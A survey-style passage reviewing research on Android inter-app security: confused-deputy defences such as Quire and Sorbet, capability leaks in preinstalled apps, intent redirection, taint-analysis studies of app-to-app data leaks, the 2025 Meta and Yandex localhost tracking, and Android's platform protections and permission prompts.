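The researchers tested their system with 50 popular apps and asked 25 students to use as many of the apps' features as possible. The system detected all the attacks the researchers had prepared, including Soundcomber. They never saw it block a legitimate request, which surprised them because some of their rules were broad and the system often had to assume that data could flow both ways between two apps.

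The result probably depends on the apps they chose. Most of these worked independently and exchanged data through Android's own databases, apart from functions such as "share with". Apps like Beer Cloud, which can't do their job without another app, would be a harder test. The delays were small. A new decision took about 6 milliseconds on average, and a stored one took less than half a millisecond.

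Bugiel and colleagues raised a compatibility problem with all of these defences. Developers expect an app to be able to use any permission the user has granted, so they often write no code to handle a refusal, and an app that unexpectedly loses a permission is likely to crash. Bugiel and colleagues also saw two problems with IPC Inspection in particular. The extra copies of a deputy share one sandbox, so the system does not properly isolate them from each other. The Linux kernel enforces some permissions, including internet access, and Felt and colleagues modified a different part of Android, so it was unclear how IPC Inspection would take those permissions away.

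### Forbidden flows and named exceptions

*Modeling and Enhancing Android's Permission System* (Fragkaki, Bauer and colleagues, 2012) presents a fourth design, Sorbet, which has two kinds of protection and lets developers state what they want to prevent and which exceptions they need.

The first, like Quire's check, normally requires every app in a chain of requests to hold the permission that the last step needs. But an app can request a privileged version of a permission, which lets it use that permission even for callers that lack it. Unlike in Quire, this exception appears in the manifest, where the system can read it before the app runs.

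The second protection restricts where information can go. A component can declare that any app that reads its data may not afterwards use another permission, such as internet access. An app can request an exception to that restriction at installation.

Fragkaki and colleagues showed how the two work together with four lightly modified apps: a manager for private files, a text editor, an encryption app and an email app. They wanted users to be able to email private files, but only in encrypted form. The file manager forbade apps that read its files from using the internet. The encryption app received an exception to this rule, and the email app received the privileged version of the internet permission so that it could send messages on behalf of apps without internet access. As a result, a private file could leave the phone only by passing through the encryption app first. The system relies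 on that app to encrypt the file and does not check the result.

The researchers also proved, in a mathematical model of Sorbet, that the design has the properties they wanted. Roughly, if a permission protects a component, installing an app without that permission should not create any new chain of requests to the component unless a declared exception allows it. They showed that Android lacked this property. Neither the proof nor the case study of four apps, whose policies the researchers wrote themselves, can show whether developers would write sensible restrictions or ask for too many exceptions.

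All four designs can stop an accidental deputy. They differ mainly in what developers must do and in who can approve a request like Beer Cloud's.

| Design | What the system tracks | What developers must do | Who can allow an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPC Inspection | The permissions an app has left after each message | Request extra permissions or handle refusals | The user, through a prompt that was only proposed |
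| Quire | The list of apps behind a request | Mark functions in the prototype, and decide when to act on the app's own authority | The deputy's developer |
| Bugiel and colleagues | Communication among apps, files, network connections and system services | Nothing | Whoever writes the phone's policies |
| Sorbet | Chains of requests and restrictions on data | Declare restrictions and exceptions in the manifest | The user, when installing an app that asks for one |

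None of these designs can identify a legitimate request from permissions alone. A malicious app that wants a secret photograph and a beer app that wants to scan a barcode both ask a more privileged app to use the camera. Whether the request is legitimate depends on what the privileged app does with it and whether the user agreed to it. An AI agent that acts on text from strangers raises the same question, and researchers have considered reducing its permissions in a similar way.

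### Flaws in preinstalled and downloaded apps

Felt and colleagues had attacked apps that came with every Android 2.2 phone. Manufacturers also add their own software to Android. *Systematic Detection of Capability Leaks in Stock Android Smartphones* (Grace, Zhou and colleagues, 2012) examined the preinstalled software on eight popular phones from leading manufacturers. It used the term *capability leak* for cases where an app could reach sensitive data or functions without the required permission.

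Grace and colleagues used their tool, Woodpecker, to look for leaks of 13 privileged permissions. They found that 11 leaked on at least one phone, and that a single phone leaked up to eight. These figures count permissions, not apps, so they can't be compared directly with the 15 attacks on the core apps. But they show that a phone could have these leaks before its owner had installed anything, so the problem was not limited to a few careless developers in an app store.

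Preinstalled apps that act for other apps are especially useful to an attacker because they are on every phone of the same model and may have permissions that no downloaded app could get. The same is true of an assistant that a manufacturer builds into the phone.

Researchers also kept finding vulnerabilities in downloaded apps. After removing false alarms, CHEX's developers were left with 206 vulnerable apps. They used the broader term *component hijacking* for attacks that use an exposed component to reach an app's private data or its permissions. Li, Bartel and colleagues (2014) used a tool that follows data between components to analyse 2,000 randomly chosen apps from Google's store. It reported 986 potential leaks in 185 apps, about 9% of the sample. The researchers also generated apps to exploit the leaks. When they ran some of these by hand, 75% of the leaks they tested proved exploitable.

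The 9% is much lower than the 37% that Felt and colleagues considered at risk. But Felt and colleagues counted apps that met the basic conditions for re-delegation, while Li and colleagues looked for particular paths through the code, so the lower figure does not mean that apps had become safer.

### A message inside a message

Intent redirection is a form of the same error in which another app can use the deputy's identity as well as its permissions. An intent can contain another intent. An app might use this to remember what to do after a login. It opens the login screen with an intent that contains a second intent for the next screen, and sends the second one when the user has logged in.

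If other apps can open the login screen, a malicious app can supply the inner message, and the system will treat the trusted app as the sender. The message can then reach components that are closed to other apps, because an app can always start its own components. It can also pass on temporary access to files that the trusted app can read.

This closely resembles the case of Hardy's compiler. The malicious app cannot open a private screen, but it can give the screen's address to an app that can. The forwarding app has to check where the inner message will go and what access it carries, or refuse to forward messages from outside at all. Checking only the outer message is not enough, because it may be an ordinary login request. The Android system itself now includes protections against such redirection.

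### Deputies inside Android

Android's own code also contains deputies. Apps use most of the phone's features through system services, which run in the background with high privileges. There are more than 100 of these services, with thousands of functions that apps can try to call. Each function is supposed to check whether the caller may use it.

The functions often call one another, which can let an app bypass a permission check. Suppose an app may call function A but not function B. If A calls B in another process, B receives the identity of A's service instead of the app's. B's permission check then succeeds because the service is privileged. Unless A has made an equivalent check or limited what the app can obtain, the app now has access to B through A. Quire's list of callers would have preserved the app's identity, but Android 8.1, the version researchers later examined, still lost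 it in such calls.

*Semi-Automated Evaluation of Access Control Enforcement in the Android Platform* (Gorski, 2020) describes a tool called ARF that searches for these cases. ARF maps the calls among the functions and compares the permissions each one checks. It marks a path as suspicious if the first function lacks a check that the last one makes. It then discards paths that are very unlikely to be dangerous, such as those that only system software can start.

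On Android 8.1, ARF found 15,483 paths and narrowed them down to 490. Gorski read the code for all 490 and judged 170 to be vulnerable. Those 170 paths started at 86 functions, because several paths can start at the same one. One function let any app exempt itself from limits on using the network and keeping the phone awake, although the function that granted the exemption required a permission reserved for the system. Another, which reported free storage space, could reveal how much temporary data other apps had stored. According to the service's documentation, requests about other apps needed a special permission, but the function removed the caller's identity before it fetched the information.

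Only 72 of the 86 functions involved re-delegation. The other 14 were missing a check in the function itself. More than half of the 86 were listed only because they let an app keep the phone awake, which drains the battery but does not expose private data. Gorski identified the flaws by reading code and did not build working attacks. When he wrote the thesis, he was still discussing with Google which flaws were valid.

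The other 320 paths show how hard it is to automate this judgement. In 237, the first function called the second without making the same permission checks, but its code gave the app no way to obtain the protected data or use the protected function. In 5 others, the first function returned only a harmless part of the data. A rule that required every function in the chain to make the same checks would have flagged these as well. Of the rest, 15 required a token that the app could get only from a properly protected function, and 63 could not occur on a running phone.

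Gorski, Thorn and colleagues (2022), in *FRED*, looked for a related flaw in which a service opens a protected file for an app. The Linux kernel checks the permissions of the service, which has access, rather than those of the app that called it. The researchers examined three versions of Android 10, two for Google's Pixel 3a and one for Samsung's Galaxy S20. In the basic version for the Pixel, their tool narrowed 6,287 functions to 23 for a person to review, and 10 of these gave apps improper access. The other two versions had the same 10, and Samsung's had two more.

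In the most serious cases, any app could list, rename or remove online accounts that the phone's owner had shared between users of the phone, which normally only the app managing the account could do. Google rated three of the 12 flaws as moderately severe and fixed them in June 2020. Samsung gave the same rating to the two flaws on its phone, both of which could temporarily disable a function, and released fixes in September 2021. The other seven were minor, and Gorski and colleagues acknowledged that at least one might not count as a vulnerability.

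The Samsung phone had 12,169 functions that apps could try to call, almost twice as many as the basic version of Android. Most of the additional functions that opened protected files were safe, but someone had to check them. Each function that a manufacturer adds to a privileged service is another place where the service may act for an app without checking the app's permissions.

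## How did private data leak from one app to another?

A permission controls which apps can obtain private data, but not what they do with it. An app with permission to read the phone's location can pass it to another app through a message, a file or a network connection. Researchers examining code have found more than a million pairs of apps in which one could pass private data to the other. They have observed far fewer actual transfers, and the best documented were deliberate and did not use Android's messages.

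### Following private data

Most of this research uses *taint analysis*. The researchers choose sources of private data, such as the function that returns the phone's location, and exits, such as the functions that send a text message or write to a file. A tool marks any data that comes from a source. When the code copies marked data or combines it with other data, the tool marks the result too. If marked data reaches an exit, the tool reports a leak.

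Some tools trace private data while apps are running. *SIAT* (2020), for example, extends Android to trace marked data through messages, using more than eighty different marks. Such a tool detects a leak only if the code responsible runs, so most of the large studies examine code without running it.

Messages make the data harder to follow. *IccTA* (Li, Bartel and colleagues, 2015) describes an app with two screens. When the user taps a button, the first screen reads the phone's device ID and puts it in a message that opens the second screen, which sends the ID out by text message. The first screen asks Android to open the second instead of calling it directly, so an ordinary analysis can't follow the ID from one to the other. The researchers' tool, also called IccTA, rewrites a copy of the app so that the first screen calls the second directly, and then follows the data as usual.

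Private data is even harder to track when it crosses from one app to another. Suppose app A may read the location but not use the internet, and app B may do the reverse. A sends B a message containing the location, and B uploads it to a server. Analysing A alone shows data leaving in a message, as it does in many harmless apps. If B is analysed alone, it appears to upload the contents of a message, with no sign that they are private. The permissions look harmless too, since neither app has both. A tool can detect the leak only if it matches A's message to the component in B that accepts it.

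### Working out where a message goes

To match messages with recipients, a tool has to work out the description in each implicit intent. Some apps build this description while they run, or use a different one in each branch of the code. *Effective Inter-Component Communication Mapping in Android with Epicc* (Octeau, McDaniel and colleagues, 2013) introduces a tool that calculates every description a message could have at the point where the app sends it. If a banking app names the recipient in one branch but not the other, Epicc records both possibilities, which ComDroid could not do.

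The researchers ran Epicc on 348 randomly chosen apps and 838 popular ones from Google's store. Epicc could fully determine the description at about 92% of the places where the random apps sent a message or registered to receive one, and at 94% of those in the popular apps. The paper calls this share "precision", but it does not measure how many warnings were correct. Epicc did not follow private data, so it could not detect whether a message contained any. Despite the 94% figure, Epicc resolved every message in only 23% of the popular apps.

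A later test suggests that such tools also miss many messages. Bosu, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Collusive Data Leak and More*, ran IC3, Epicc's successor, on 1,000 randomly chosen apps. It failed on 123 of them and found 30,640 messages in the rest. The researchers' improved version failed on 83 and found 39,080, partly because IC3 searched only once for code that responds to events such as taps, although that code can set up responses to further events. Both versions found the same 27 messages in a standard set of small test apps, so those tests would not have revealed the problem. Bosu and colleagues were comparing their own tool with a competitor, but the gap is large.

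IC3 also had trouble with descriptions it could not determine, because it treated them as if they could contain any text and might therefore match almost any recipient. Bosu and colleagues cite research finding that 95% of the connections based on such guesses were impossible. They left these connections out of their own work, at the risk of missing some real ones.

### Leaks between parts of one app

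Li and colleagues used IccTA to look for complete paths from a source of private data to an exit. It reported 2,395 leaks in 337 of 15,000 randomly chosen apps from Google's store (2.2%), and 534 leaks in 108 of 1,260 malicious apps (8.6%). These leaks passed between components of the same app, so they do not show that another app received the data.

IccTA's reported precision of 96.6% comes from about 30 small test apps whose leaks the researchers knew in advance. They did not measure how many of IccTA's reports about real apps were correct.

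"Leak" also had a broad meaning. The most common destination was the app's own settings storage, which appeared 1,188 times across both collections, compared with 665 for web requests and 15 for text messages. Other apps normally cannot read those settings, so an app that saved the user's location for its own use could count as leaking it. Other reports were more serious. One app passed the device ID to a component that displayed offers, and that component sent it to a remote server over an unencrypted connection.

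### Why pairs of apps are harder

The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of apps, from 1,596 among 57 apps to about 6 billion among 110,150. An earlier method merged each pair into a single app and analysed the result. When Bosu and colleagues tried it on the 57 apps, it could merge only 501 of the 1,596 pairs, and analysing those took 203 hours.

The researchers' own tool, DIALDroid, needed 6.1 hours for the same 57 apps because it analyses each app only once. It records which of the app's messages may contain private data and what the app does with data from messages it receives. It then uses a database to match senders with recipients. Skipping messages without private data saves most of the work, since only about 0.57% of the possible connections in a sample carried private data.

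Bosu and colleagues applied DIALDroid to 100,206 of the most popular apps in Google's store and 9,944 malicious apps. These are the results for the apps from the store:

| What the receiving app could do | Sending apps | Receiving apps | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get data it has no permission for, and pass it on | 33 | 1,792 | 16,712 |
| Get data it has no permission for, with no onward path found | 62 | 44,514 | 1,032,321 |
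| Get data it has permission for, and pass it on | 21 | 1,040 | 6,783 |

All these paths used implicit intents, which is why so few senders produced so many pairs. One app that displayed prayer times put the user's location in a general request to send text, and 1,540 other apps could accept such a request. DIALDroid counted each of those apps as a separate pair, although they all resulted from one developer's decision. For data to leak through any of these pairs, someone would need both apps on the same phone and would normally have to pick the receiving app from a list.

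False alarms multiply in the same way. Every leak DIALDroid reported in test apps was genuine. But when the researchers checked ten randomly chosen pairs of real apps by hand, five of the receiving apps could not use the data. One needed a file's location but would have received a device ID. Its manifest allowed more kinds of data than its code could handle, so each app that sent the wrong kind added another false pair.

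The choice of exits also inflated the totals. Across both collections, about 97% of the exits in these leaks were the receiving app's settings storage or the phone's log, which newer versions of Android had already closed to other apps. When Bosu and colleagues counted only a short list of functions for internet connections and text messages, the 16,712 pairs fell to 325 and the 6,783 to 19. The short list may have missed some ways of sending data, but the original totals are a poor measure of how much data could leave the phone.

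Nextgov's *When Apps Secretly Team Up to Steal Your Data* (2017) reported that the study had found more than 20,000 pairs of apps that leak data, but the researchers had examined the apps' code without watching any of these pairs exchange data.

### Accident or collusion?

Two apps *collude* if they are meant to combine their permissions, as in the Soundcomber attack. Blasco, Chen and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to narrow the search for colluding apps. Their method first lists the protected data each app uses and how it communicates, then applies logical rules to pick out groups that could collude. Only those groups go through slower taint analysis.

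Even a complete path does not show that anyone planned it. Harmless apps exchange messages all the time, and *Android Inter-App Communication Threats and Detection Techniques* (2016) identifies this as a major difficulty in classifying pairs of apps. Bosu and colleagues looked for pairs with the same developer, where a leak would be easier to plan. They found 200 connections that gave the receiving app data it had no permission for, but 194 involved only the name of a country. The other six, in three pairs of apps, involved the phone's specific location. In one pair, a price-comparison app could pass that location to a shopping-advice app.

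Malicious apps made up 9% of the whole collection but sent the data in 52% of the leaks in which the receiver passed it on. This suggests that malicious apps handle private data more often than other apps, but not that they colluded with the receiving apps, because unrelated apps can also match their messages. Bosu and colleagues said they could not reliably infer the developers' intentions.

Apps can collude without their developers cooperating. Many apps contain the same third-party library, for example to display advertisements, and a library can use the permissions of whichever app contains it. Taylor (2017) pointed out that a library present in several apps on one phone could combine the data it collects from each. The developers of those apps might not know this is happening.

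### Shared storage and the clipboard

Apps can exchange data without sending each other messages. On older versions of Android, many apps could read and write the same area of storage. Any app could also read the clipboard, which might contain a password the user had copied. An app that puts data in either place does not control which apps read it, and tools that match messages with recipients do not detect the exchange. Later versions of Android restricted access to both.

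The studies described here did not measure clipboard reading, but Reardon, Feal and colleagues (2019), in *50 Ways to Leak Your Data*, caught apps using shared storage. They started with the data that left the phone and worked backwards:

1. They ran 88,113 apps from Google's US store, many in several versions, on real phones. A program tapped and swiped at random for ten minutes in each version.
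2. They recorded the network traffic, decrypted it where possible and searched it for the phone's identifiers and location.
3. If an app sent data that it had no permission to read, they took its code apart to find out how it had got the data.
4. They then searched all the apps for the same code.

| Data obtained without permission | How apps got it | Apps seen doing it | Apps containing the code |
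|---|---|---|---|
| The phone's permanent serial number (IMEI) | From a file in shared storage | 13 | 159 |
| The phone's own network address | Through an unguarded system function | 42 | 12,408 |
| The Wi-Fi router's address, which can reveal the location | From a system file or the router itself | 5 | 355 |
| The location | From the user's photos | 1 | 1 |

Only the IMEI passed from one app to another. The apps in the other rows bypassed the permission system without help from another app. Libraries from two Chinese companies, Baidu and Salmonads, transferred the IMEI. When an app with the right permission contained one of these libraries, the library saved the IMEI in a shared file. The same library in an app without the permission could then read the file and send the number to the company. Reardon and colleagues confirmed this for both companies by replacing the stored identifiers with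 their own values and seeing the apps send those instead.

Baidu's library was in 153 apps, including Samsung's browser. Of these, 133 had permission to read the IMEI directly, and the other 20 could get it only from the file. Those 20 had at least 700 million installations combined, but the researchers did not measure how many phones had a file written by another app.

Network traffic can also falsely suggest a leak. Another 70 apps sent the phone's location without permission to read it, but in most cases an advertising service had apparently estimated the location from the phone's IP address and supplied it to the app.

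Reardon and colleagues reported their findings to Google and the US Federal Trade Commission. Google paid them a reward and announced that Android 10 would fix many of the problems. The researchers objected that this left out people whose phones could not run Android 10. They argued that Google should fix privacy flaws on all supported versions, as it does with security flaws.

### From the browser to Facebook

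In June 2025, researchers disclosed that Meta and Yandex, a Russian internet company, had been linking people's web browsing to their apps. *Bridges to Self* (Vlummens, Girish and colleagues, 2026) explains how. Millions of websites contain a tracking script from one of the two companies. The browser is supposed to keep such scripts away from other apps, and users can clear their cookies or browse in private mode to make tracking harder.

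A phone can also open a network connection to itself, using an address called localhost. To wait for these connections, an Android app needs only the internet permission, which the system grants automatically. Browsers let websites open these connections without asking the user.

When someone visited a website with Meta's script, the script sent a cookie identifying the browser to the Facebook or Instagram app on the same phone. The app forwarded the cookie to Meta, which could then link the visit to the person's account. Yandex's system worked in the other direction. Its apps, including Yandex Maps, gave identifiers for the phone to Yandex's script on websites, and the script sent them to Yandex. Clearing cookies or using private mode did not prevent the linking.

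Yandex had used this method since 2017 and Meta since September 2024. Yandex's apps waited about three days before accepting connections, so automated tests were unlikely to catch them. Yandex's unencrypted connections also created an accidental leak, because another app could listen for them and learn which sites the user visited. The researchers built an app to demonstrate this leak but did not report finding any app that exploited it.

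To see how common the method was, the researchers visited 100,000 popular websites with a program that imitated an Android phone. In the April 2025 test from the United States, 17,368 sites tried to contact localhost through WebRTC, a browser technology for direct connections such as video calls. Meta was responsible for 99% of these. In another test, the scripts often did this before the user had agreed to cookies. No Meta or Yandex apps were present to receive the data, so these figures count attempts to send it. The researchers confirmed the transfers separately on phones that had the apps. They found no sign of the practice on iPhones, although a test showed it was technically possible.

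Meta and Yandex both stopped the practice on 3 June 2025, the day it was disclosed. According to PPC Land (2025), Meta's script no longer contained most of the code for sending the cookie. Android Authority (2025) published a statement, apparently from Yandex, that the company was removing the feature from its apps and was in contact with Google about the app store's rules. Goodin (2025) reported in *Meta & Yandex allegedly abuse Android protocols for user de-anonymization* that Google said it was investigating.

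Chrome's developers blocked the specific connections the companies had used. In October 2025, Chrome also began asking users for permission before a website could contact the phone itself or other devices on its local network. The new prompt covered ordinary web requests, but its support for WebRTC, which Meta had mainly used, was still experimental.

### Which transfers did researchers observe?

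Studies tend to overcount leaks when they examine code and undercount them when they run apps. Random tapping rarely gets past a login screen, for example, so Reardon and colleagues treated their results as a minimum. The main figures therefore measure different things, and none is a count of people whose data leaked.

| Study | Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Octeau and colleagues | 92% and 94% of places in the code | Messages whose descriptions the tool could determine, whether or not they contained private data |
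| Li and colleagues | 337 of 15,000 apps | Possible paths between components of one app |
| Bosu and colleagues | 16,712 and 6,783 pairs | Possible paths through two apps |
| Reardon and colleagues | 159 apps | Code that could share the IMEI through a file |
| Reardon and colleagues | 13 apps | Observed transfers of the IMEI by apps without permission to read it |
| Vlummens and colleagues | 17,368 websites | Observed attempts to contact an app, with actual transfers confirmed on test phones |

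## Which platform protections worked?

Since 2011, Google and Apple have changed their systems many times to stop apps from intercepting, forging or misusing messages. Judging whether a change worked requires measuring how many apps it reached and whether it stopped the flaw in those apps. Most of Android's changes reliably block one specific mistake, but many reach only apps that their developers have updated. No study appears to have counted vulnerable apps before and after any of these changes.

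*An Analysis of Pre-installed Android Software* (2019) reports that 6,849 preinstalled apps, on phones from 166 manufacturers, potentially opened at least one screen to every other app. Android tightened its rules on open components two years later, so this count could serve as a baseline for a before-and-after comparison. However, nobody seems to have repeated the count, and the original figure includes screens that developers opened on purpose.

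The protections also differ in who has to act before they take effect.

| Who has to act | Protection | Introduced | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | Content providers are closed by default | Android 4.2 (2012) | Apps built for Android 4.2 or later |
| The system | Developers must state whether a component with an intent filter is exported, and whether others may alter a pending intent | Android 12 (2021) | Apps built for Android 12 or later |
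| The system | Implicit intents reach only exported components | Android 14 (2023) | Apps built for Android 14 or later |
| The system | Hardening against intent redirection | Android 16 (2025) | All apps, unless the developer opts out |
| The developer | Verified web links | Android 6.0 (2015) | Apps whose developers set them up |
| The developer | Strict matching of intents to filters | Android 16 (2025) | Apps whose developers switch it on |
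| The store | Limits on full-screen notifications | 2024 | Apps built for Android 14 or later |
| The user | Permission prompts while the app is running | Android 6.0 (2015) | Apps built for Android 6.0 or later |
| The user | Notices when an app reads the clipboard | iOS 14 (2020), Android 12 (2021) | All apps |

### Closed unless the developer opens it

Content providers, which were once open to other apps unless the developer closed them, got a safe default early. *A Sink-driven Approach to Detecting Exposed Component Vulnerabilities in Android Apps* (2014) notes that Android 4.2 ended the open default but that older versions had to keep it. The same app's provider could therefore be closed on a new phone and open on an old one.

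Developers could still export other components by accident until Android 12 required them to declare whether a component was exported. According to *Behavior changes* in Google's Android Developers documentation, the development tools cannot build an app for Android 12 without this declaration, and the app cannot be installed on a phone running Android 12. Google recommends keeping components closed to other apps in most cases, except for the app's main screen.

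This rule forces developers to make the decision, but they can still make the wrong one. CommonsWare's *Random Musings on the Android 12 Developer Preview 1* (2021) predicted that tens of thousands of developers would run into a baffling error message and that almost none of them would have read the documentation. Google later made the messages in its tools clearer, but a developer in a hurry might still open a component just because the app worked that way before.

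The same version introduced the requirement to declare whether others may alter a pending intent. CommonsWare worried less about apps' own code than about the software libraries inside them, because some no longer received updates. Developers can quickly fix their own code, but they may have to replace a faulty library or wait for someone else to fix it.

Android 14 added protection for messages that developers mean to keep inside their own app, which were behind many of the flaws found in 2011. According to Android Developers, an app built for Android 14 gets an error if it uses an implicit intent to reach one of its own closed components. It has to name the component instead, which prevents another app from intercepting the message. The system also rejects a pending intent that names no recipient and that others may alter.

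Android 14 also closed a gap in Android 12's rule on exporting, which covered only components listed in the manifest. An app can register a broadcast receiver while it is running, and apps built for Android 14 must state whether such a receiver is open to other apps, unless it listens only for system broadcasts.

Chin and colleagues calculated that similar rules would have removed 7 of the 34 vulnerabilities they found, which is still the closest thing to an estimate of what these changes achieved. Android's eventual rules are not identical to the ones they considered, and apps have changed a great deal since 2011.

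### Redirection and the choice to cover every app

Android 16 introduced protection against intent redirection, the trick of hiding one message inside another. The protection covers every app, including those built for older Android versions. InfoQ (2025) reported the change in April, when Google released a late test version.

This protection reaches more apps at once than any other protection for messages because it does not depend on developers. However, it requires a new version of Android, which many phones never receive. Reardon and colleagues had raised the same objection to earlier privacy fixes.

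Google could apply the protection to every app because it expected few of them to break. According to Android Developers, the company measured compatibility during development to see which apps might have problems. Google did not publish figures on how many attacks the change would stop. Developers whose apps forward messages for good reasons can switch the protection off for a particular message, but it is unknown how many have done so.

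### Why an older app can miss a new protection

Every Android app declares its target SDK level, the version of Android its developer built it for. When Google changes how the system behaves, it can apply the change to all apps or only to those that target a recent enough version. Android Developers' *Compatibility framework changes (Android 12)* lists both kinds. For example, Android 12 restricted one rarely used window setting in all apps, but withdrew an old interface for satellite positioning only from apps built for Android 12 or later.

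Google exempts older apps from some new protections to keep them working. If Android 12 had applied its export rule to every app, older apps without the required declaration could not have been installed. But an app whose developer has abandoned it never gets the protection, even on a new phone, and the phone's owner has no easy way to tell.

Target levels cause a different problem when a rule restricts the app that sends a request, because a malicious app's author chooses its target level. Christan, who tested messaging on an Android 17 phone in 2026, found a system interface that checked permissions only if the calling app was built for Android 12 or later. An app could avoid the check by declaring an older version. Since Android 14, phones have refused to install apps built for versions before Android 6.0, but they still accept many versions older than Android 12.

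Christan also recorded the state of seven security changes related to messaging. Three were switched off for all apps, and four applied only to apps built for Android 17. Preinstalled apps are often built for the newest version, so the four changes probably covered many of them. They did not cover apps built for older versions, which included most store apps at that point. The source code contained no explanation for switching off the other three, but Christan thought Google had made a trade-off for the whole system.

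### Protections that developers switch on

Protections can take a long time to arrive, as strict matching of intents to filters did. Without it, any app can send an explicit intent to an open component, even if the intent doesn't match the component's filter. Strict matching blocks those intents, as well as intents with no action. In Android 16, developers can turn it on for their own apps.

Android Developers expect strict matching to have a limited effect at first, because it protects only apps whose developers know about it and choose to use it. Google plans to make it the default eventually but says it has to manage the change carefully to avoid breaking apps.

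Android's guide to intents describes similar matching as already applying to apps built for Android 13 or later. That is hard to reconcile with the notes on Android 16, which describe it as optional for developers. Christan also found that a setting with the same purpose was off for all apps on the Android 17 phone. Developers therefore cannot safely assume that the system filters messages for them.

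Link verification also started poorly. When Liu and colleagues scanned Android apps in 2017, only 2.2% of those that registered web addresses passed verification.

Android 12 moved closer to Apple's stricter approach. Phones with Android 12 or later open ordinary web links in the browser unless an app has passed verification or the user has approved it for that website. Developers who want links to open in their apps now have a good reason to set up verification. This has probably raised the share of apps that pass by a lot, but nobody appears to have repeated the scan.

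Even if more apps adopted verification, it would not protect the receiving app from a forged request, because it determines which app opens a link. Christan points out that another app can still open the same screen by naming it directly. Custom schemes have no verification. The 18 sensitive registrations that Christan found were spread over at least 15 of Google's own packages, nine years after the internet standard that warns about them. Christan attributes this to the extra work of setting up verified links, since Google's engineers presumably know about the risk.

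Android also offers optional protections for content providers. A provider turns each request into a database query, and the calling app supplies parts of that query as text, such as which records it wants and how to sort them. If the provider doesn't check this text, the caller may be able to read or change data that the provider was not supposed to share. Developers can use three checks to reject extra commands in the caller's conditions, limit the columns a caller may ask for, and refuse unexpected keywords.

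These checks worked wherever Christan found them in use. But developers have to turn on each one, and some had protected one part of a query but left another open. Christan recorded 13 cases in which unchecked text reached a database query. One of the three changes that Google had switched off would have enforced strict checking for certain providers.

### Deadlines in the app store

Google can also put pressure on developers through its store. Some notifications take over the whole screen, even when the phone is locked. They are meant for incoming calls and alarms, but in Android 11 any app could automatically get permission to show them. According to Android Developers, Google Play set a deadline of 31 May 2024, after which it would withdraw the automatic permission from apps built for Android 14 unless they were for calls or alarms.

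This rule also had gaps, because apps installed before the phone was updated to Android 14 kept the permission, and users could grant it to any app in the settings. The rule addressed a permission that apps misused directly, not a flaw in messaging, so it shows only that the store can take a power away from a whole class of apps.

For messaging, the store's minimum target level is probably more important. Google Play requires new apps and updates to be built for a recent version of Android, and it raises the minimum every year. An app that is still being updated will come under the Android 12 and Android 14 rules sooner or later, whether or not its developer cares about security. Apps that nobody updates and apps from outside the store can keep targeting older versions.

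Google Play also warns developers when it detects known flaws in their apps and sets deadlines for fixing them. Outside researchers do not appear to have measured how many apps changed as a result, separately from the effect of new Android versions. Store review can't be relied on to keep out malicious apps either, since Apple's reviewers approved the test apps that Xing and colleagues submitted.

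### Did people read the list of permissions?

Permissions rely on the user to decide which apps can have private data. At best, they stop an app from getting the data in the first place. They do little against re-delegation, because the prompts do not mention other apps that may have triggered the request.

In 2011, Android showed users a list of permissions just before they installed an app. Users could refuse only by cancelling the installation. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues reported on whether this worked. They surveyed 308 Android users online, then met 25 others in a coffee shop and asked them to install an app on their own phones. The researchers introduced themselves as computer science students and did not mention security, so that people would behave as usual.

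In the survey, 17.5% of people said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. In the interviews, the figure was 4 out of 24. Another 10 knew the permissions list existed but didn't look at it, and the remaining 10 (42%) had never noticed it. Some participants had given up reading the lists. One had stopped worrying about the location permission because so many apps asked for it.

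People who did read the list often misunderstood it. Only 8 of 302 survey respondents correctly answered all three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct choice and no wrong one, but about half of the answers included at least one correct choice. Android's wording also misled people. Android listed the permission to make phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many respondents thought the permission let an app charge their credit card as knew that it let the app place calls.

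Felt and colleagues saw some value in the permission lists. A fifth of the people they interviewed could describe a specific time when permissions had made them cancel an installation. Nearly all the interviewees read other users' reviews, so a few careful people could warn the rest. But the lists did not directly protect most users.

### How often apps use what they have

A prompt shown when an app requests data gives the user more information for deciding whether to allow it. *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015), a field study published the year Android adopted such prompts, showed why they would not be enough. For a week, 36 people used phones with a modified version of Android 4.1 as their main phones. The modified system recorded each time an app used a permission.

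The phones recorded 27 million requests, and in 75% of them the user had no sign that the app was running. The screen was off for 60% of the requests. Most were harmless checks, such as whether the phone had a connection. But apps also read the phone's location in the background throughout the day. Android's location icon appeared for only 0.04% of location requests, because apps mostly used methods that did not trigger it.

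At the end of the week, the researchers showed the 36 participants screenshots of what they had been doing when an app requested sensitive access, and told them what the app had requested. Thirty of them would have blocked at least one request. The participants wanted to block 149 of the 423 requests (35%). In about half of those cases, they thought the app did not need the data for what it did; one participant, for example, could not see why an alarm clock needed his location.

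A prompt for every sensitive request would have interrupted each person about 213 times an hour. iOS already asked only the first time, but a map app that is allowed to read the location while the user is looking at the map can then read it at night without asking again. Wijesekera and colleagues suggested that the system learn to predict which requests would surprise the user and ask only about those.

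The sample was small, and people may tell a researcher they would block something but then allow it when they want to use the app. Whatever the exact percentage, though, one answer to one prompt cannot express what a user wants in every later situation.

### What changed when prompts came at the moment of use

Unlike the old lists, runtime prompts let people refuse a permission and keep the app. Studies of these prompts have found that people refuse about one request in six. *Exploring decision making with android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* found that participants, all in the United States, accepted 84% of requests. They were comfortable with 90% of the permissions they granted, so they may have granted the other 10% reluctantly.

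Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, repeated parts of that study on a much larger scale. They used online advertisements to recruit 1,719 people in ten countries and regions, who installed an app that recorded their decisions for 30 days and sometimes asked for their reasons. Participants refused access in 16.7% of about 36,000 decisions. They refused microphone access most often, about 30% of the time, and storage access only 12% of the time.

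This is about half the share of requests that people wanted to block in the 2015 study, but we can't conclude that half of all unwanted requests get through, because the two studies measured different decisions. Participants in the 2015 study judged individual uses of data, many of them in the background, after a researcher had pointed them out. Cao and colleagues recorded people's answers to prompts that appeared while they were trying to do something else.

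People refused 26.9% of the requests that surprised them and 12.2% of those they had expected. They often refused because they did not use the feature or thought the app should not need the data. This suggests that many users think about a prompt, at least briefly, rather than tapping just to dismiss it.

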